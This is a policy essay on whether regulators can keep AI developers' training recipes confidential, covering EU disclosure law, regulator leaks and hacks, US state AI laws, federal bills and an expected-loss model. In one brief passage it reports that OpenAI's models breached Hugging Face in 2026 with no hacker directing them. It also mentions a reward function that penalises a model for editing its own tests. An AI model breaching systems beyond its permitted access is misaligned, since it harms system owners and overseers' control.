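Suppose the AI Office is investigating whether the developer's code completer is really an agent, and a journalist requests the recipe. If the courts accept a presumption of confidentiality for AI Act files, the Commission could withhold all six items without examining them. The journalist could still argue that there is an overriding public interest in disclosure, but this would be hard to show for the reward functions in item (c), because the public can learn whether the model is an agent without seeing the code used to train it.

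If the courts reject a presumption, the Commission could still use the exception for investigations, but it would have to explain how releasing each document would harm the investigation. Releasing the reward functions might let the developer's supporters and critics put pressure on officials before they reach a conclusion. Releasing the total compute seems less likely to disrupt the case. Another exception protects documents on matters that an institution has not yet decided, but only if disclosure would seriously undermine its decision-making.

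It is less certain that a presumption applies before a formal investigation begins. In the cases that established presumptions, the documents belonged to files on ongoing proceedings. A recipe that the AI Office had requested in a routine check might not qualify. The same problem arises with the Commission's October 2026 questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, which it sent without having opened formal proceedings. The journalist in the X case complained that the Commission had already refused two other requests under the Digital Services Act without a formal investigation.

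### After the investigation closes

Closing the case weakens the developer's position, because disclosure can no longer disrupt the investigation. The General Court rejected a presumption of confidentiality for PTC's report partly for this reason, since the European Commission had authorised Translarna a year before anyone requested the report. But the Commission could still argue that a presumption based on commercial interests continues. Its 2024 rules extend how long presumptions apply. ClientEarth, an environmental law group, argues in its *Request for internal review* that this extension breaches the duty to interpret exceptions strictly.

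If the Commission examined the filing item by item, the developer would have a good chance of protecting items (c) and (d) (the tasks, rewards and schedule). The General Court said in PTC's case that information about how a company manufactures a medicine remains protected, and these items are the AI equivalent. The developer would still have to be precise. For example, it could say that a particular function penalises a model for editing its own tests, that finding this function took months of failed experiments, and that a competitor could copy it in an afternoon. The same approach should protect the data proportions in item (b) and a detailed architecture in item (a).

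The names of the data sources are harder to protect. Any that appear in the developer's public summary are no longer secret. For the others, the developer would have to explain why competitors do not already know them and how learning them would help a competitor. Judges are unlikely to regard avoiding copyright lawsuits as a commercial interest that deserves protection. To keep total compute confidential, the developer would have to show what a competitor could calculate from the figure, as it would in the United States.

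Much of item (f) would probably become public. The EMA treats clinical study reports as generally releasable once a medicine's authorisation procedure has ended, although it considers redacting innovative study designs and methods of analysis. By analogy, the Commission might release the model's scores and withhold an original way of testing for deception. The developer could point out that AI developers have no equivalent of data exclusivity. The EMA reassured PTC that this protection would stop competitors from using PTC's study to get their own drugs approved.

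Protection also lasts only as long as the document's content justifies it. The limit is normally 30 years, though the Commission can extend it to protect commercial interests. A recipe could lose its value much sooner. Once other laboratories had adopted better methods, the developer would struggle to show that releasing an old training schedule would harm its commercial interests.

The 2001 regulation covers only documents that EU institutions hold. If the AI Office had sent a copy of the recipe to a national authority, a requester could ask for it under that country's access law, which might have different exceptions and treat the public interest differently.

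## How well have regulators kept secrets in practice?

Regulators have lost companies' secrets when officials attached the wrong file to an email and when hackers broke into agency computers. A confidentiality law can punish an official who discloses a secret, but it can't prevent either kind of leak. Officials have also shared or used filings on purpose, over the owners' objections.

### Secrets that officials published by mistake

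The incident closest to a leaked training recipe involved a thyroid tablet called Unithroid. In 1999 its maker, a small New York company, sent the FDA an application for approval that described the order in which it added the ingredients, the steps that formed the tablets, and the processing of the active ingredient. The FDA approved Unithroid in August 2000 and posted these details on its website the next day. The company discovered them in December. According to the company's complaint, the FDA removed the last of them in late January, five months after posting them. The D.C. Circuit accepted the complaint as true for the purposes of its decision in *Jerome Stevens Pharmaceuticals, Inc. v. Food & Drug Administration* (2005).

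The company had doubled its staff and spent $2 million on expansion. It said it then had to lay off half its workforce and destroy tablets worth up to $30 million, and it demanded more than $1.3 billion. But the FDA had also let competitors keep selling unapproved tablets for three years after it approved Unithroid. The company's estimate assumed that it and one other manufacturer would have split 90% of the market, which would have been possible only if the FDA had kept its August 2001 deadline for approval. The FDA said it had checked the competitors' applications and found that none used the posted information.

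The D.C. Circuit let the claim for damages proceed without deciding how large the loss from the disclosure was. An AI developer would find its loss at least as hard to prove. If a competitor released a better model six months after a leak, the developer would have to show that the improvement came from the leaked schedule rather than the competitor's own research or a larger computing budget.

Redaction can fail too. In June 2007 the Federal Trade Commission was trying to stop the supermarket chain Whole Foods from buying a rival. It told a court that companies would supply less information if their secrets reached others in the same industry. In August it accidentally disclosed Whole Foods' secrets in that case. Its staff had blacked out the passages without deleting the text underneath, so anyone who downloaded the document could copy the hidden words and read them. A regulator could make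 the same mistake if it blacked out the reward functions in its published findings on an AI model.

### One agency's error rate

Only one of these incidents has a usable error rate. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) collects reports of injuries from household products. Under a provision called section 6(b), it generally can't give the public information about a named manufacturer until the company has had a chance to comment. On 1 April 2019, the consumer group Consumer Reports told the CPSC that one of its routine replies to a data request had included information covered by this rule.

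The agency's staff first found 29 recipients, then a few more, and dated the problem to 2017. A staff report for the Senate Commerce Committee still put the number at 29 that October. The agency's independent auditor then hired forensic accountants to examine 16,700 emails with attachments that the responsible employees had sent since 2010. They found protected personal or company information in 1,725 emails to 556 recipients, according to the CPSC Office of Inspector General's *Report of Investigation Regarding the 2019 Clearinghouse Data Breach* (2020). The table counts only the emails that contained company information.

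| Period | Emails examined | Emails with protected company information | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2010 to 19 October 2016 | 13,562 | 1,096 | 8.1% |
| 20 October 2016 to June 2019 | 3,138 | 288 | 9.2% |
| Whole period | 16,700 | 1,384 | 8.3% |

The rate had been almost as high in the years before October 2016, when a new method of tracking requests began. Managers had blamed the leak partly on that method.

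The one-in-twelve figure is a poor estimate of how often a regulator would leak a training recipe. The auditors counted unencrypted staff emails, some of which may have gone to people who were entitled to the contents. But they couldn't count releases by fax, disc or secure file transfer, because the agency kept no records of them. The material was also much less sensitive than a recipe. Nancy Cowles, who ran the consumer group Kids In Danger, said that it "would be public in any other agency", according to ISHN's *Safety agency probes data breach amid complaints about muzzling of hazard information*.

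For a training recipe, the causes of these failures matter more than their rate. The CPSC Office of Inspector General found almost no written procedures, supervision or training for this work. Hundreds of employees could open a shared drive of protected files that they had no need to see. Earlier audits had warned about encryption and access, and management had agreed to six recommendations but carried out only one. For years, senior managers had signed statements that their controls worked, although they knew otherwise.

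The agency sent formal FOIA requests to a separate office that handled redaction. The leaks came from ordinary data requests, for which the staff who held the data redacted it and replied themselves. A developer that studied only a regulator's FOIA procedure would have missed the problem.

The National Law Review's *CPSC Unauthorized Disclosure Notifications* (2019) told affected companies that they had "no real redress". The agency asked the recipients to return or destroy the files, and all but one reportedly did. Consumer Reports destroyed the personal data but kept the information about manufacturers.

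Careful redaction takes time, so staff shortages could make such errors more common. After mass layoffs at the FDA, Ropes & Gray's *Protecting Trade Secrets in FDA Submissions from FOIA Disclosure* (2025) warned drug companies that the agency would probably have fewer people to review requests for records. The law firm was describing a risk, not a leak that had happened.

### What hackers have taken

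In late 2020 hackers broke into the European Medicines Agency (EMA) while it was assessing the first COVID-19 vaccines. The agency said in a series of public updates, *Cyberattack on EMA*, that the hackers had got into only one computer application. Through it they reached documents belonging to several companies. Pfizer, BioNTech and Moderna confirmed that the hackers had accessed some of their files. Moderna's came from discussions before it had formally applied for approval. Stolen documents appeared on hacking forums as early as 31 December, according to NetSec.News' *Hackers Behind European Medicines Agency Cyberattack Publish Stolen COVID-19 Vaccine Data*.

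The European Medicines Agency told the companies, and the police opened an investigation. A competitor that read the leaked documents would still have needed a factory, clinical trials and its own approval before it could sell a vaccine. A competing AI laboratory already has the computers and engineers to start testing a leaked reward function the same week.

In 2016, thieves broke into the SEC's filing system and stole information that was easy to profit from. Companies can send the SEC a test file before an official filing, to check that the system will accept it, and some put their real quarterly earnings in these files. The SEC alleged that a Ukrainian hacker got past the system's login controls, copied the files and passed them to traders, who traded shares before at least 157 earnings announcements and made at least $4.1 million.

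Most of that money came from investors on the other side of the trades. The SEC said the companies had chosen to use real figures in their test files, so their exposure was also avoidable. A developer could make a similar mistake by sending its actual reward functions in a draft or a trial upload.

The SEC detected the intrusion in 2016 but did not disclose it until September 2017. It charged nine defendants in January 2019 and later settled with two of the traders, according to SecurityWeek (2020).

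In January 2024 an intruder spent up to four days in a system run by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps other organisations prevent such attacks. Chemical plants had used the system to report on their dangerous materials and defences. CISA (2024) told the plants that the intruder might have seen their security plans and assessments of their weak points, though its investigators found no evidence that anyone copied data out. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the agency couldn't rule out theft.

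That uncertainty is itself a problem, because a company can't sensibly replace a production method, as it would a stolen password, each time somebody might have read it. CISA's letter to the plants is dated 20 June, almost five months after the intrusion, although journalists had reported the attack in March, as The Record's *CISA confirms hackers may have accessed data from chemical facilities* notes. Congress had let CISA's authority to run the chemical-security programme lapse in July 2023, but the agency still held the files when the intrusion happened six months later.

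### Officials who share or use a secret on purpose

Some disclosures are routine. The EPA has announced that it would hand over pesticide documents in lawsuits under court orders that restrict their use to the litigation. This gives more lawyers and experts access to the files, and the EPA has to rely on those people to follow the orders.

A regulator's use of one company's secrets to advise another is harder to detect. Vanda Pharmaceuticals sued in 2023, alleging that FDA officials had relied on details of how it manufactured two drugs, Fanapt and Hetlioz, when they told makers of generic copies what their applications needed. Vanda claimed that this took its property without compensation. The Congressional Research Service's *Vanda Pharmaceuticals, Inc. v. United States* describes the legal question as novel and reports that the Court of Federal Claims entered judgment for the government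 in January 2025.

The court ruled that Vanda couldn't claim confidentiality for specifications it had not developed itself, according to BioSpace's *Vanda loses confidentiality complaint over FDA's talks with generics developers*. The judgment therefore doesn't show that officials may freely pass on a company's own methods. But AI developers could face a similar problem. If a regulator proposes a safety threshold, a developer adopts it, and officials then recommend it to a competitor, the developer might struggle to show that the threshold was ever its secret. It would need dated records of which ideas it had before its engineers spoke to the regulator.

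In 2025 the concern shifted to people from outside the agency. In January, President Trump ordered agencies to open their unclassified records and computer systems, as far as the law allowed, to teams from the new Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), whose public face was Elon Musk. Unions sued to keep the teams out of the Department of Labor, which holds workplace safety files on Musk's companies and their competitors. In February, a federal judge twice declined to block access while the case continued.

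In April, Daniel Berulis, a technology specialist at the National Labor Relations Board, told Congress that about 10 gigabytes of data had left the board's network after DOGE staff arrived. The board handles disputes between employers and unions, and its case files can include confidential business information. The board replied that it had investigated and found no breach.

These disputes did not establish that any company's secret reached a competitor. They still matter for the example filing because Musk controlled xAI, a competitor of OpenAI and Anthropic, throughout. If a federal agency had held those two companies' recipes at the time, teams associated with Musk could have asked to see them. The Trade Secrets Act would forbid a federal employee to pass a recipe to xAI, but it would do much less to stop an employee with authorised access from reading one.

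### What the known cases leave out

People usually discovered these incidents because the secret turned up somewhere visible. Unithroid's maker found its process on a public website, Consumer Reports chose to tell the CPSC what it had received, and the EMA's hackers posted what they stole on forums. An intelligence service that copied a training recipe would have good reason to hide it, so the thefts that would worry a developer most are the least likely to appear in any list. Even the CPSC, which knew it had a problem and searched three times, found only a fraction of the recipients that the outside accountants did.

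There are also few totals to compare these failures against. It isn't known how many secret manufacturing files the FDA held when it published Unithroid's, or how many attacks the EMA had repelled before 2020. One loss would be alarming among 500 files but a good record among 500,000. Successes also go unreported. A list of failures therefore can't show that regulators are generally careless, and a short list wouldn't show that they are safe.

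The record for AI secrets may well differ from this one. An AI regulator would hold fewer and more valuable documents than the CPSC, and could guard each one more closely. But it would face stronger attackers. OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face in 2026 without any hacker directing them, and an agency's computers might be no better defended than a technology company's.

### How often companies lose secrets themselves

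A developer that refuses to file its recipe can still lose it through its own staff and computers. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Over about a year, while developing ties to Chinese technology companies, he had uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files about Google's AI computing systems to a personal account. Google has experienced security staff but didn't notice at the time, partly because he had copied the material into a notes application and converted it into PDF files.

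In August 2025 xAI sued a former engineer, alleging that he had copied confidential files before leaving for a job at OpenAI. The accusation comes from an interested party, but departing employees are an obvious way for secrets to leak. Engineers can also lawfully take their general knowledge to a competitor, and California, where several leading laboratories are based, doesn't enforce most noncompete agreements.

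Companies also publish their own secrets by accident. In March 2026 Anthropic, a leading AI developer, included the source code of its programming agent, Claude Code, in a public software release, and people copied it widely before the company could withdraw it. The code was not a training recipe, but the error was much like the FDA's with Unithroid.

Some of the people charged over the SEC hack had also taken part in a scheme to steal the same kind of secret from newswires, the private firms that distribute companies' announcements. This is the nearest thing to a direct comparison between government and private custodians. The newswire scheme produced more than $100 million in illegal profits, according to SecurityWeek. The SEC theft produced at least $4.1 million. These figures show that a secret can be at greater risk with a private custodian than with a government one, but not that the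 SEC had better security, because the newswires may simply have held more announcements or been attacked for longer.

None of this gives a rate for companies either, because they don't have to report every theft of a secret and may not notice it. What a developer needs to know is how much filing would add to the risk it already runs. If the chance of losing the recipe in a given year is *p* at the developer and *r* at the regulator, and the two are independent, the combined chance is:

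1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)

Suppose *r*, the chance that filing leaks the recipe, is 1%. This figure is invented because there is no evidence for a real one. If a developer already has a 10% chance of losing the recipe, filing would raise the total to 10.9%. If a very secure developer has a 1% chance, filing would nearly double it, to almost 2%. Developers with the best security therefore have the most reason to object to filing, and an objection from a careless developer is not very convincing.

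The risk grows with each additional organization that holds the recipe. If the regulator sent copies to two contractors and two other authorities, and all five had the same 1% chance of losing it, the chance that at least one of them did would be about 4.9%. Assuming independence also understates the risk from the regulator. A thief who can't get into the developer's systems will look for whoever else has the file, and would have reason to put five times the effort into a regulator that holds five laboratories' recipes.

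The formula also leaves out how much damage each loss does, which may vary greatly even between equally likely losses. An engineer who changes jobs takes part of a recipe to one competitor, while an official who posts it online gives all of it to everyone.

### Is a short document harder to protect?

Laboratories have put much of their security effort into protecting model weights, which are very large files. A model with 100 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes, while a written recipe of 50 pages might take up one megabyte. If the developer's network limited outgoing data to one megabyte a second, stealing the weights would take more than two days and stealing the recipe would take one second. Anthropic announced limits of this kind in May 2025 for the systems that hold its weights. Such a limit gives security staff time to notice the theft of a model, but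 it would do almost nothing to protect a document.

A person can also easily take a method away without copying a file. Someone who had read the Unithroid application could have repeated the order of the ingredients from memory. The same is true of an instruction such as "reward the model only after it passes tests it has never seen". Nobody could memorise the weights or the thousands of exercises in item (c) (the reinforcement learning tasks and reward functions), but a competitor might not need the exercises once it knew which kind worked.

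Even part of a recipe can be useful to a competitor. Industry representatives have long worried about professionals who lawfully gather information on a company and piece together how it operates. That concern led the Senate to ask its auditors at the GAO to review the EPA's practices. A leaked page of item (d), the training schedule and settings, could fill a gap for someone who had already inferred most of the rest from job advertisements and published papers.

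Stolen methods are also difficult to trace. A competitor that borrows a training method will write its own code, and the finished model may contain nothing that identifies the source. A large dataset is easier to trace, because its owner can plant a few false entries and look for them in a competitor's copy. The FDA could say that no competitor had used Unithroid's process because it had the competitors' applications to compare, but an AI developer would have no such files.

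One advantage of a short document is that it doesn't need to be on a network. Officials can keep 50 pages in a safe, number the copies and record who reads them. They can't easily do that with a dataset that many employees have to search every day, as the CPSC's staff did. The CPSC, the EMA and CISA all lost control of material on connected computers. A single paper copy would not have been exposed to those failures, though its readers could still have leaked it.

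## Would these protections persuade a developer to hand over the full recipe?

A developer would probably not volunteer its full training recipe, because at present it would gain almost nothing. If access to a large market depended on filing, the developer would probably file. But it could still leave out the useful details, and the recipe would then be of little help to a regulator.

### Why drug and pesticide makers file their secrets

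Monsanto filed its data because it could not sell pesticides without doing so. Drug makers are in the same position, and losing the American market would cost most of them far more than a leak.

Drug companies also have protection that doesn't depend on officials keeping secrets. A patent gives an inventor exclusive rights, normally for 20 years from the application date, in return for publishing the invention. By the time a company asks for approval of a new drug, it has usually published the molecule in a patent, and a chemist could also identify it from the tablet. The secrets left in the filing are mostly manufacturing details and test results, and data exclusivity limits how competitors can use the test results. Even if officials leaked the whole file, a competitor could not lawfully sell a copy until the patent expired.

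AI developers lack most of the protections that drug makers have besides secrecy. No US law requires them to get a regulator's approval before they release a model, and no law gives them data exclusivity. They can apply for patents on training methods, but since the Supreme Court's 2014 decision in *Alice v. CLS Bank*, courts have rejected many software patents as abstract ideas. A patent is also hard to enforce when a competitor uses the method inside its own data centre. Secrecy therefore provides most of a recipe's protection, and a leak would harm its owner more than a similar leak would harm a drug maker with a patent.

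### What the states have asked for

Legislators could copy the main incentive by requiring developers to file a model's recipe in order to sell it. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most capable models, but none of these laws requires the recipe.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (California Legislature, *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models*, 2025). Developers must publish a short report on each new model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set.

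These documents overlap with the example filing mainly in item (f), the safety test results, which they only summarize. A report under the law also suggests that total compute, item (e), was above 10²⁶ operations, but not by how much. The law doesn't require developers to disclose the data mixture, the reward functions or the training schedule.

SB 53 lets developers redact the published documents where necessary to protect their trade secrets. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as they can without revealing the secret. They must also keep the original text for five years, but SB 53 doesn't require them to show it to anyone.

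The risk summaries and safety incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. This protection is simpler than FOIA's Exemption 4 because the state need not show that the contents are commercial or confidential. But California may forward incident reports to the federal government after "strongly" considering the risk to trade secrets, and a federal agency would have to apply FOIA to its copy.

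New York's RAISE Act repeats California's redaction right almost word for word in its final text, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). The governor signed the first version on 19 December 2025 and the amended one on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. A first violation can cost them $1 million and each later one $3 million, while California's limit is $1 million per violation.

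The New York act also has what looks like a drafting error. It exempts from the state's records law any risk assessment that a developer files under section 1421, but the duty to file those assessments is in section 1422. A requester could argue that the exemption covers nothing. A court would probably read the exemption as legislators evidently intended, and the state could also invoke the trade secret exemption in its general records law, but a developer would prefer not to rely on either.

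New York could require more disclosure without passing another law. The office within the Department of Financial Services that administers the act may consider additional reporting or publication requirements that promote safety and transparency. A developer could object that this power doesn't cover reward functions. If a court disagreed, the developer would again depend on the general records law for confidentiality, because the act's exemption covers only incident reports and risk assessments.

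The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). A week later, the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported. Registration covers a company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, but no technical information.

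Illinois went further by requiring an annual independent audit. Its governor signed the law on 6 July 2026, and the audits begin in 2028 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor may see unredacted documents, but the developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and can forbid notes and copies. The developer redacts the audit report before the state receives it. The auditor would see the recipe only if it needed it to check whether the developer had complied with the law.

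Legislators may have been this cautious because they distrusted their own confidentiality laws, or because they thought they could manage catastrophic risks without recipes. Either way, no state has yet tested whether a developer would hand over its recipe.

### What Congress and the White House have considered

Federal officials have come closer to asking for a recipe. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule under the Defense Production Act that would have required developers to report quarterly on training runs above 10²⁶ operations. Officials could then have sent them questions about the training, the security of the model's weights and the results of safety tests. The department had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the executive order behind it in January 2025. Section 705(d) of the Act would have governed the confidentiality of the developers' answers.

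A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 is much more demanding. U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy. A developer would have to supply whatever the department needed for it, which could include:

- the model's underlying code;
- the training data;
- the weights;
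- the software that runs the model; and
- detailed information about the training and architecture.

This list would cover the whole example filing. The bill also creates the same incentive that works for drugs, since nobody could release a covered model without complying. The fine would be at least $1 million for each day in violation.

The bill provides for classified testing, but it has no confidentiality clause forbidding officials to disclose what developers file. A developer would therefore have to rely on Exemption 4 and the Trade Secrets Act, and would probably get no compensation if Congress later decided to publish the files.

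The developer might also worry about what officials would do with its recipe. The programme would have to propose options for controlling AI that surpasses human abilities, "including potential nationalization". The bill was still in the Senate Commerce Committee in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's *S. 2938 (119th) Bill Overview*.

A newer House bill addresses secrecy in more detail. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed it on 23 July 2026 with support from both parties, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill, U.S. Congress' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would let developers redact trade secrets from their public documents but require them to send the Commerce Department the unredacted text. The largest developers would also have to hire a government-licensed verifier with access to unredacted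 material. The bill would exempt the verifiers' reports and supporting material from FOIA. That exemption doesn't extend to the unredacted copies of developers' public documents, which a different section of the bill covers.

Congress had not passed either bill. None of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The state laws may not last. An earlier draft from Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (June 2026).

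### What developers have been willing to disclose

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all published the training data summaries that California's AB 2013 requires, though xAI also sued to block the law. Hattingh thinks it would be highly unusual for a summary as general as OpenAI's or Anthropic's to contain a trade secret. If so, those two companies' compliance shows little about whether they would hand over a full recipe.

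The companies have given governments more in private. In September 2025 each company described its work with government testers in the United States and Britain, who received early access to models and non-public details of the safeguards. Those details could help someone defeat the safeguards, but they mostly concern how a company prevents misuse of a finished model, so a competitor would learn much less from them than from item (c), the reinforcement learning tasks and reward functions.

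OpenAI and Anthropic also backed the Illinois audit bill, while trade groups warned that audits could expose sensitive systems (*Illinois passes SB315 requiring annual third-party audits for frontier AI*, from the news summary site Particle News). Legislators had amended the bill to address concerns from Anthropic and others, partly about how auditors would protect proprietary information (*Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, My Rewind 93.5). Under the resulting bill, an outsider reads the documents on the developer's premises. That arrangement is probably the best guide to what these companies will accept.

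xAI's conduct suggests that the audience matters as much as the information. It has fought a public summary in California, but by signing the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice it agreed to describe its riskiest models' training to the AI Office in confidence. Even that description is only a high-level one.

### Do redaction rights let developers avoid accountability?

Hattingh (2025), in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, criticised the redaction rights in the bills then pending in California, New York, Illinois and Michigan. Even the fact that a developer has achieved some capability can be a trade secret. Suppose a developer invents an efficient safety test that a competitor could reproduce from the basic idea alone. The developer could lawfully redact the entire test, and readers could not judge whether it was any good.

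A developer can also redact material that is only arguably secret. Often the validity of a trade secret claim isn't settled until a court hears it, so the company has a strong incentive to claim too much in the meantime. Hattingh noted that the drafts outside California let officials ask for the unredacted text, but the final laws are weaker on this point. New York's law has no such provision, although the state's attorney general might get the text during a lawsuit, and the Illinois law gives officials only a redacted audit report.

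Hattingh also objects that if states protect AI trade secrets without exception, developers will come to expect that protection. Under the Monsanto decision, that expectation could help them claim compensation when a state later wants to publish a secret. Hattingh therefore proposes barring developers from redacting a trade secret if the public needs it to understand a catastrophic risk.

Developers answer that competitors can read a public document too, and that companies would write less if they couldn't redact. They can add that SB 53 and the RAISE Act forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a company can't use a redaction to support a lie. These are good reasons to allow redactions, but they don't explain why nobody should check them. In California, a developer that blacked out an embarrassing test result and called it a trade secret would face no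 routine review.

The objection to unchecked redactions is even stronger for a confidential filing, because competitors don't see the filing. If the developer in the example could redact its reward functions before filing, the regulator could not tell whether the supposed code completer was an agent.

But Hattingh's proposed exception would make a developer more nervous about filing, because a law that reserves a right to publish weakens any later claim to compensation.

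### An illustrative calculation

The numbers in this calculation are invented, except for one estimate of market share. They show which considerations matter most, not what any real developer would lose.

Suppose the recipe is worth $1 billion to its owner while it stays secret. (Amodei's figure of $100 million was for individual algorithmic secrets, and a full recipe contains many.) Suppose also that the recipe's value halves every year as competitors catch up, that the regulator has a 1% chance of leaking it each year, and that after a leak the developer could recover 10% of its loss in court.

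The recipe's value shrinks anyway as it ages, and filing adds the chance that a leak destroys what is left. The expected loss from filing is:

expected loss = *V* × (1 − *s*) × *r* ÷ (*r* + *d*)

Here *V* is the value, *s* is the share recovered, *r* is the yearly rate of leaks and *d* is the yearly rate at which the value decays, or 0.69 divided by its half-life in years. With the numbers above, the expected loss is about $12.8 million. The table shows the effect of changing one number at a time.

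| Number changed | New value | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | | $12.8 million |
| Value of the recipe ($1 billion) | $100 million | $1.3 million |
| | $10 billion | $128 million |
| Time in which the value halves (1 year) | 3 months | $3.2 million |
| | 3 years | $37 million |
| Yearly chance of a leak (1%) | 0.1% | $1.3 million |
| | 10% | $113 million |
| Share of the loss recovered (10%) | None | $14.2 million |
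| | 50% | $7.1 million |

Better security therefore helps more than better rights to compensation. Reducing the chance of a leak by 90% cuts the expected loss by about 90%, while raising the recoverable share of the loss from 10% to 50% cuts it by less than half.

**If the law compels the filing**, the developer compares this loss with the sales it would lose by refusing. Illinois legislators estimated that their state, California and New York make up roughly 40% of the US AI market, according to Dougherty (2026). If all three required the recipe, a developer with $5 billion in annual US revenue would lose about $2 billion of it in the first year by leaving those states. Even if only a tenth of that were profit, the $200 million would exceed every loss in the table.

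The result would change only if at least two of the numbers were unfavourable. A $10 billion recipe whose value took three years to halve would have an expected loss of about $373 million, which is more than the lost profit but less than the lost revenue.

Whether a developer files the recipe or leaves the market depends on the market's size. If a state with 1% of the US market demanded the recipe, the developer might well leave, giving up $50 million in revenue and perhaps $5 million in profit. So a small state has much less power to compel a filing than the federal government or the EU.

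**If the filing is voluntary**, the developer loses no sales by refusing, so even a small risk is a reason not to file. To file, it would need a benefit worth more than $12.8 million. A regulator might provide one by applying its lighter rules for narrow systems only to developers that had filed. If those rules saved the developer $20 million, it would file. Hattingh describes a similar federal proposal on AI liability, which would offer legal protection to developers that publish certain information and let them redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety.

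A cautious developer would also see the risk as worse than the average loss. Most filings would cause no loss, but a few would cost the developer hundreds of millions of dollars. A large company might accept that risk, but a start-up whose recipe is its main asset might not survive such a loss. The calculation also leaves out harm to other people. If a hostile government stole the recipe for a dangerous model, the public could lose more than the developer, so a regulator should want stronger security than the developer would demand.

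The formula also assumes the developer has nothing to hide. A developer that had secretly trained its code completer as an agent would have another reason to refuse, because an honest filing would subject it to the strict rules. Voluntary filing would therefore tend to attract the developers whose recipes worry the regulator least.

### When a vague filing pays

A developer that must file can reduce its risk of theft by leaving out the valuable details. If a vague filing gave a thief nothing useful, it would save the developer the whole $12.8 million. Whether that saving justified a vague filing would depend on the penalty and the chance of detection.

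If a recipe law had the same maximum penalty as SB 53, $1 million per violation, the vague filing would save a developer money even if detection were certain, at least until the state brought a series of cases. Under the Hawley and Blumenthal bill, a 30-day violation would cost at least $30 million, so the vague filing would save money only if the chance of detection was below about 43%. The EU's maximum fine for a developer with a worldwide turnover of $10 billion would be $300 million, and full disclosure would then be cheaper even if the chance of detection was only 5%.

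So the threat of losing a market may make a developer file a document, but its quality depends much more on whether the regulator can recognise a bad one. The calculation ignores the developer's reputation and its staff's honesty, which would also have some effect.

A regulator can make vagueness easier to spot by asking narrow questions. On a filing form, it could ask for the largest number of steps in any training task, the tools available to the model, and the share of compute that went to tasks with more than 50 steps. A vague paragraph may be literally true, but a false answer to one of these questions is a misstatement.

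The regulator can also ask for a random sample of the tasks and their scoring code. If 5% of the tasks trained the model to act as an agent, a sample of 60 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time:

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95

The developer would then file 60 tasks instead of thousands, so a leak would reveal less. Sampling fails if the developer leaves suspicious tasks off the list the regulator draws from. To catch that, officials would have to compare the list with the training logs or rely on an employee to report it. SB 53's AI whistleblower rules mainly protect employees who manage the risk of serious safety incidents, and an engineer who writes reward functions might not qualify. California's general whistleblower law would still protect that engineer in some cases.

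### When everything is marked secret

Developers can also cause problems by marking too many pages as confidential. A company loses nothing by marking a page but may forfeit protection for a page it leaves unmarked, so its safest course is to mark every page. Officials then can't tell which pages need to stay in a safe. They must also consult the company whenever someone requests harmless material, and the public may never see safety results that were not secret.

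One remedy is to make each confidentiality claim specific and temporary. A New York bill would have required companies to say which parts of a record should be exempt from the state's records law and for how long. Reinvent Albany's *Group Memo of Support for A1410* (2026) argued that ending permanent exemptions would show the public more about government spending. The Business Council's *S.5000 (Hoylman-Sigal)/A.1410 (Rosenthal)* replied that the change could cause accidental releases of trade secrets and would burden agencies and companies. The bill died in June 2026, according to BillTrack50's *NY A01410*.

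The business group is right that an agency might release a still-valuable training schedule because the company forgot to renew its claim. An AI regulator could reduce that risk by warning the developer before a claim expired. Renewing claims would also be a fairly small burden for a 50-page recipe, though not for a drug application of many thousands of pages.

Officials could also be allowed to challenge a trade secret claim. Hattingh points out that federal law already allows this for hazardous chemicals, where members of the public can petition for a challenge, and that several states have similar rules for fracking. Under the FRONTIER Act, federal officials and participating state attorneys general could ask the Commerce Department to review an overbroad redaction in a verifier's report. The department would have 30 days to decide and could read the original in private.

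Over-marking would be less of a problem for the recipe itself than for most regulatory filings, because nearly all of items (c) and (d) would be genuinely secret. Disputes would mostly be about the names of the data sources, the total compute and the safety results. A regulator could ask the developer to file those separately, with a reason for each confidentiality claim, so that nobody would have to open the file containing the reward functions to settle a dispute over a failed safety test.

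## Which legal changes would make handing over a recipe safer?

Legislators can make a filing safer by protecting the recipe better once officials have it, or by letting officials hold less of it. The table compares how five changes would affect the five harms: public release, help to a competitor, sharing, leaks or theft, and use as evidence.

| Change | Harm it reduces | Harm it leaves | Cost to oversight |
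|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on release | Public release, and some sharing and use if the law covers them | Leaks and theft | The public loses harmless parts too |
| Right to sue | Careless or improper disclosure by officials | Theft by hackers, lawful sharing, use as evidence | Officials hesitate to share warnings |
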